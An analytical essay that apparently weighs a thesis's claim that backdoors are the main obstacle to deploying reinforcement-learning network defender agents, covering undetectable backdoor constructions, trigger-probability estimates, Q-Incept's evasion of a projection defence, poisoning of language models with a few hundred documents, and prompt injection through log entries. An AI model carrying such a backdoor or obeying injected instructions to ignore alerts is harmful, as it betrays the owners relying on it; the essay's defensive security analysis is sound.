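Goldwasser, Kim, Vaikuntanathan and Zamir proved in *Planting Undetectable Backdoors in Machine Learning Models* (2022) that some backdoors cannot be detected by any practical test. Their results concern classifiers, which sort inputs into categories, and depend on standard cryptographic assumptions.

One construction uses a digital signature. The attacker adds a hidden check that treats part of the input as a signature on the rest, and changes the classifier's answer if the signature is valid. Only the attacker has the private key needed to produce valid signatures. A tester who found an input on which the clean and backdoored classifiers disagreed would have forged a signature, which cryptographers believe nobody can do in a reasonable time. This applies only to testers who can run the classifier but can't look inside it, where the check might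 be visible.

A second construction remains hidden even from a tester who can read every weight and all the training data. It applies to certain training methods that begin with a layer of random weights. The attacker follows the training procedure correctly but draws the "random" numbers from a slightly different distribution that contains a secret pattern. To tell the two distributions apart, the tester would have to solve a problem that cryptographers believe no efficient program can solve.

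A policy that chooses from a list of actions acts as a classifier, so the signature construction should carry over to deep RL if the observation is large enough to hold a signature. A test that only tries out observations therefore can't guarantee that every policy it passes is free of backdoors, which limits what an assurance case could claim from such tests.

The result doesn't show that the attacks tested so far are undetectable. TrojDRL, Q-Incept and InfrectroRL don't use these constructions, and several detectors find some of these attacks. The second construction also doesn't cover the ordinary networks that PPO trains, though other constructions may. An intruder would also have difficulty presenting a valid signature, which is an exact pattern of data, because scans and break-ins give only rough control over what a defender observes.

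The plain CAGE defender is also too small to hide a backdoor in this way, because a computer could list its preferred action for every possible observation. If the defender had Rathbun and colleagues' extra input, the owner could make the list twice, once with that input at 0 and once at 1. The backdoor would show up as a huge number of observations for which the defender switches to doing nothing.

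A trigger made of ordinary alerts would also be on the list, but the owner would have to recognise it. The owner could, for example, pick out every observation in which a server shows a new exploit and the defender does nothing, though some of these would be mistakes unrelated to a backdoor. For defenders with memory, or with inputs such as packet counts, the list would be far too long to compute.

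### Removing a backdoor without finding it

An owner may be able to remove a backdoor without knowing whether there is one. Goldwasser, Shafer, Vafa and Vaikuntanathan showed this for some tasks in *Oblivious Defense in ML Models* (2024). Their method relies on a known regularity in the correct answers, which the attacker can't change.

Suppose the correct answer f(x) is linear, so that f(x + r) = f(x) + f(r) for any inputs x and r. Suppose too that the arithmetic wraps round like a clock, so that adding a random r to x makes every input equally likely. The owner has a model h that is right on 99 per cent of inputs but wrong on x, which contains a trigger. Instead of asking the model about x directly, the owner picks a random r and calculates

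h(x + r) − h(r)

The model now receives two inputs that are each completely random, so the trigger is gone. The chance that either answer is wrong is at most 2 per cent. Repeating this with different values of r and taking the most common result gives the right answer almost every time.

The 2024 paper extends this idea to answers that are close to linear or polynomial functions, with a method that corrects one input at a time. For another class of functions, a second method removes every backdoor from the model at once. Neither method needs access to the weights, so both work even on backdoors that no efficient test could detect.

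The best action for a network defender has no such regularity. When a scan on one host coincides with an exploit on another, the best response isn't the sum of the best responses to each. Bharti and colleagues' projection also works without detecting anything, since it treats every observation the same way, but its guarantee depends on the trigger, which the attacker chooses. For now, an owner can more easily limit the damage by restricting the defender to a list of permitted actions, which applies whether or not it has a backdoor. That would stop a backdoor that makes the defender restore the wrong server, but not one whose target action is to do nothing.

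## Why are backdoors called the bottleneck, and does the argument hold?

Vyas calls backdoors a bottleneck throughout the thesis, but the strength of the claim varies. In the introduction, Vyas describes them as a more severe bottleneck than other security threats, and in the final chapter as the most significant obstacle to deployment. Elsewhere, Vyas hopes to stop them from "becoming a bottleneck" in fields such as network defence, which implies that they aren't one yet. The final chapter's claim is the hardest to support. It rests on a review of network defence research and a judgement about which problem needs work first.

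### Twenty-five requirements and ten gaps

The review covers 55 papers. To assess them, Vyas drew up a table of requirements, mainly from a NATO and US Army design for defender agents, a white paper from the Alan Turing Institute, and DARPA's plans for CASTLE. The table has 11 requirements for simulators and 14 for agents, in six groups: generalisation, high-level decision-making, learning, cooperation between agents, cooperation between researchers, and resilience. Backdoors come under resilience. One requirement is that simulators should be able to include attacks on the learning algorithm, such as backdoors.

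By Vyas's assessment, even the winner of CAGE Challenge 2 missed five requirements: keeping its performance on a real network, explaining its decisions, continuing to learn, working with other agents, and withstanding attacks on its algorithm. The table doesn't rank the requirements, so it gives no reason to treat vulnerability to attack as more serious than the other four failures.

From this assessment, Vyas derived ten gaps in the research:

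| Gap | Why it matters, according to Vyas |
|---|---|
| Resistance to attacks on the AI, including backdoors | an attacker could take over the defender and eventually the network |
| Attacker agents that keep gaining new techniques | defenders fall behind current attacks |
| Explainable decisions | staff won't trust or approve the defender |
| Several agents working together | nobody notices a lone agent's mistakes outside working hours |
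| More varied deception | attackers learn to recognise identical decoys |
| Realistic simulators | the defender doesn't recognise a real network and acts wrongly |
| Realistic decoys | attackers see through them |
| The impact of wrong actions | the defender could shut down important processes |
| Realistic actions and observations | agents trained on simplified ones may be unusable in practice |
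| New simulators | researchers have few places to test agents |

Almost any of these gaps could stop an organisation from using a defender agent, so the list alone doesn't explain why the first should take priority.

### Why Vyas chose backdoors

The first gap includes evasion attacks as well as backdoors. Vyas considers evasion relatively well understood and the errors it causes temporary. A backdoor changes the policy itself and can stay hidden during validation. Few researchers had studied backdoors in deep RL even on Atari games, so Vyas argues that the work should start with Atari and move to network simulators later.

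The lack of research on backdoors is a good reason to study them, but it doesn't show that they are holding up deployment. In the abstract of the same review's journal version, Vyas and colleagues highlight explainability, continuous learning and realistic training environments, and don't mention backdoors. An abstract has no room for all ten gaps, but the choice suggests that the papers they reviewed don't by themselves point to backdoors as the bottleneck.

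Vyas also overstates how little backdoors in network defence have been studied. In the thesis's review chapter, Vyas writes that no existing work had directly addressed them, but the final chapter discusses Q-Incept, an attack that Rathbun and colleagues had already used to plant a backdoor in a CAGE Challenge 2 defender. Vyas objects that this attack was unrealistic and that nobody had tested it against existing defences on that network. The first objection is fair, because the trigger was an extra input that an intruder couldn't set through network activity. However, one of Vyas's own suggestions for CAGE is to change an entry in the defender's observation directly, which has much the same weakness.

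### The argument in four premises

Vyas doesn't set out the case formally, but it depends on four premises:

1. A backdoored agent passes its tests.
2. An intruder can present the trigger.
3. The agent has the authority to do harm.
4. No available defence is dependable.

If all four claims are true, an owner who can't vouch for an agent's origin can't safely let it act alone. If the first or fourth is false, the owner can catch or remove the backdoor. If the second is false, the backdoor stays dormant, and if the third is false, it can do little damage.

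### Would tests miss the trigger?

Suppose a trigger fixes 40 of the 52 bits that a CAGE Challenge 2 defender observes, and a tester tries ten million random observations. If every bit is equally likely to be 0 or 1, each observation contains the trigger with probability 1/2⁴⁰, or about one in 1.1 trillion. The chance that any of the ten million contains it is therefore about

10⁷ / 2⁴⁰ ≈ 1 / 110,000

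A tester who knows the simulator can do much better. The four bits for each host have only five valid codes, so a trigger that covers ten hosts is one of 5¹⁰ combinations, or about 9.8 million. The table shows how often triggers of different sizes would appear, on average, in ten million tests:

| Size of the trigger | Every bit random | Random choice among valid codes |
|---|---|---|
| 2 hosts (8 bits) | 39,000 times | 400,000 times |
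| 6 hosts (24 bits) | 0.6 times | 640 times |
| 10 hosts (40 bits) | 0.000009 times | once |

If the ten-host trigger uses only valid codes, the chance of hitting it at least once is about 64 per cent. An attacker could avoid this by putting an invalid code in the trigger, but a simple input check would then reject it.

However, developers usually test a defender by running whole episodes, which never contain a pattern that normal operation doesn't produce. In CAGE Challenge 2, the attacker acts once per step, so two hosts shouldn't show a new exploit in the same step. A trigger made of new exploits on two particular servers at once fixes only eight bits of the observation, so tests on random inputs would hit it many times, but a million ordinary episodes would never hit it.

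Even a test that contains the trigger may not reveal the backdoor. Suppose the trigger occurs by chance once a year on a network where each step lasts a minute. A test of 25,000 episodes, each 100 steps long, would contain the trigger about five times. If the defender lost 100 extra points each time, its average score per episode would fall by only 0.02 points, too little to notice.

The first premise therefore holds for tests that rely on average scores. It is weaker for the plain CAGE defender, because the owner can list all of its responses.

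### Could an intruder produce the trigger?

Vyas suggests that on a network, the equivalent of a patch of pixels could be a rare combination of TCP flags (control bits in a message header) or a particular sequence of packet sizes. An intruder can easily send such traffic, but the trigger works only if it shows up in the defender's input. A CAGE Challenge 2 defender receives four bits per host, and Le and Stadler's industrial defender receives six packet counts. Neither input includes TCP flags, so a trigger for these agents would have to consist of alerts or amounts of traffic.

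This creates a trade-off between the first two premises. A large trigger is unlikely to come up in tests but is hard to produce. An intruder who acts once per step needs at least ten steps to create a pattern across ten hosts, and the defender can disrupt it in the meantime by restoring machines. A small trigger is easier to produce but more likely to occur by accident.

The trigger with two simultaneous exploits avoids this trade-off because a real intruder can attack two machines at once, but the simulator can't produce simultaneous exploits. If each exploit sets off an alert 95 per cent of the time, as most do in the simulator, both alerts would appear in about 90 per cent of attempts. If the defender had more detailed observations, an attacker would have more such patterns to choose from.

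Neither Vyas nor Rathbun and colleagues tested a trigger that an intruder could create through network activity. The second premise is plausible but not yet demonstrated for network defenders.

### Authority and defences

Whether the third premise holds depends on how much authority the owner gives the agent. An agent that only recommends actions can do little harm by itself, and the NCSC's framework would let organisations automate the least risky actions first. An agent with broad authority can also do harm by choosing a wrong action without a backdoor, which Vyas lists as a separate gap. The third premise is therefore as good a reason to work on preventing wrong actions as to work on backdoors.

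The fourth premise has good support from games, where defences that stop one kind of backdoor often fail against another. An attacker can also prepare for a particular defence. Rathbun and colleagues tested Q-Incept on the Atari game Q*bert against Bharti and colleagues' projection defence. With an ordinary trigger, one setting of the defence cut the attack's success rate to 18 per cent while the agent still played well.

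However, the projection left a visible trace of the trigger on the screen, so Rathbun and colleagues ran the same defence themselves and trained the agent to respond to the trace. They could then show the agent the original trigger, and the defence would turn it into the trace the agent had learned. Against this attack, no setting of the defence gave both a low attack success rate and a good score.

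This attacker needed to know which defence the owner would use and to have clean observations to run that defence on. Even so, the result is a reason not to rely on any single published method. The defences are mostly untested on network defenders, so nobody knows how dependable they would be there.

### What if the target action is to do nothing?

A shield can weaken the third premise by blocking harmful actions. But it normally allows the agent to do nothing, which was the target action in the CAGE experiment. A backdoored defender could therefore let an intruder reach the factory's server without taking a forbidden action.

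An attacker seems to find it easier to teach an agent to do nothing when doing nothing does the agent little harm. Rathbun and colleagues found the Atari game Breakout by far the easiest of their seven tasks to poison. The target action there was also to do nothing, and they point out that a Breakout player can often stand still for several steps without consequence. They suspect that the attack was harder in CAGE Challenge 2 partly because doing nothing is always a poor choice in that task. Real networks have no active intruder most of the time, so doing nothing is often right, and an attacker might find it easier to teach there than in the simulator.

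A designer could write a rule that requires action. For example, if a server shows a new exploit and the defender hasn't responded within two steps, the shield could restore the server. This would limit the damage from inaction, but it would also restore servers after some false alarms and miss intrusions that set off no alert.

The rule must also define an adequate response. If it only counts idle steps, a backdoor could evade it by making the defender inspect healthy machines. With enough such rules, the shield becomes a hand-written defender, and the learned policy adds less.

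Another possible safeguard comes from the gap about several agents working together. Vyas suggests that a second agent could evaluate the first and raise an alarm when it makes a wrong decision. The second agent might well detect that the first had stopped responding to an intrusion. The two should come from different suppliers and be trained with different software, because otherwise both could have the same backdoor.

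### Should realistic simulators come first?

Vyas describes eight of the ten gaps as part of one dominant challenge, which is to formulate network defence properly as a decision problem and design suitable algorithms for it. By that count, modelling is more plausibly the bottleneck than backdoors are. Better modelling would also improve research on backdoors, because nobody can judge whether a trigger is realistic when the defender's observations are unrealistic.

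The count of gaps isn't decisive, because it depends on how Vyas divided the problems. Deception accounts for two gaps and simulators for two more, and another reviewer might have merged each pair. Even a perfect simulator wouldn't expose every backdoor. A backdoored agent would perform well in it until the trigger appeared, and the trigger could be something that neither ordinary users nor the simulated attackers ever do.

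Still, some problems have to be solved first in practice. A defender that works only in a simulator isn't ready for a real network, whether or not it has a backdoor. Research on backdoors can go on at the same time, but it won't be enough to get such a defender into use.

### Would ordinary supply-chain security be enough?

Rathbun and colleagues advise developers to isolate their training systems so that attackers can hardly reach them. Vyas recommends tracking where every library comes from. Developers can do both with existing methods. An organisation that trains a small defender itself, using code it has checked, may need little more.

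Organisations also tend to deploy other products despite a similar risk of tampering that nobody can remove completely. For example, they give antivirus programs extensive control over their computers, although few customers could rule out a backdoor in one.

In a conventional program, an investigator who suspects a backdoor can look for the code responsible and explain what it does, but a policy's weights have no readable equivalent. Supply-chain security therefore works best for organisations that control the training or have good reason to trust whoever did it. It does much less for a buyer who receives only a finished agent, and the argument that backdoors are the bottleneck is strongest in that case.

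### Would language models avoid the problem?

Defenders built on large language models might replace trained policies. *LLM agents security duality* (Xu, Zhuang and colleagues, 2026) describes language-model agents that can adapt to different situations without extensive retraining, identify threats and carry out security policies. Such agents could also give reasons for their actions. They might therefore help with several of the gaps on Vyas's list, although a stated reason isn't always the real one. A better score on the CAGE challenges wouldn't show that an agent has no backdoor, because a backdoor can leave the score unchanged.

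Language models can have backdoors too, and an attacker may need little poisoned data to plant one. In *Poisoning Attacks on LLMs Require a Near-constant Number of Poison Samples*, Souly, Rando and colleagues (2025) trained 72 models with between 600 million and 13 billion parameters (adjustable weights). They added 100, 250 or 500 poisoned documents to the training data, each containing ordinary text followed by a trigger phrase and then gibberish.

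Models of every size learned to write gibberish after the trigger when trained on 250 poisoned documents, but not when trained on 100. The largest models trained on more than 20 times as much clean text as the smallest, but needed about the same number of poisoned documents. For the 13-billion-parameter model, 250 documents made up 0.00016 per cent of the training text. Earlier research had assumed that an attacker must control a fixed share of the data, such as 0.1 per cent, which for that model would have meant about 155,000 documents of the same length.

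Souly and colleagues gave a partly trained model a backdoor that made it switch from English to German. A phrase that looked similar to the trigger didn't activate it, so a tester could try something close to the trigger and see nothing wrong. Further training on clean text gradually weakened the backdoor, at a rate that depended on how the poisoned data had been mixed in.

In the other experiment, they fine-tuned a finished model, Llama 3.1 8B Instruct, to refuse harmful requests except when the trigger was present. The attack's success again depended mainly on the number of poisoned examples rather than their share of the data.

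These results don't show that anyone can make a language-model defender ignore an intrusion. The models were small by current standards, and none of them defended a network. The experiments also assume that the poisoned documents reach the training data, but a developer's filters might remove some of them.

But the attacker may need much less access than Q-Incept requires. The attacker could publish web pages and wait for a developer to collect them, instead of getting into a training machine. Presenting the trigger could also be easier. If a language model reads raw logs, an intruder can show it a trigger phrase by typing the phrase as a username or including it in a web request.

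The intruder may not need a backdoor. Xu and colleagues list indirect prompt injection, where an agent mistakes text from an outside source for an instruction, alongside backdoors and poisoning as an external threat to language-model agents. A log entry containing an instruction to ignore an alert could have the same effect as a trigger, without any tampering in advance. A plain CAGE defender isn't vulnerable to this attack because it doesn't take text as input.

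### The most frequent obstacle or the last one?

A bottleneck can be the obstacle that stops the most projects, or the one that remains when the others are solved. Backdoors don't appear to be the first kind. The pitfalls that McFadden and colleagues counted are widespread, and defender agents have rarely been used outside simulators and test networks, so most projects run into other problems before a backdoor could matter.

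The argument that backdoors are a remaining obstacle is stronger. Even if developers had a realistic simulator and a defender that coped with new attackers and larger networks, a backdoored copy of that defender could pass the same tests. Its good results would also encourage the owner to give it more authority, so a backdoor could do more harm than in today's agents.

Progress on the other gaps would still help against backdoors. Realistic simulators would include more of the events an attacker might choose as a trigger, and better explanations might reveal that an agent was ignoring an obvious alert. Backdoors would also not be the only obstacle left, because an attacker like Meijer's can beat an honestly trained defender, and checking the defender's origin would not prevent that.
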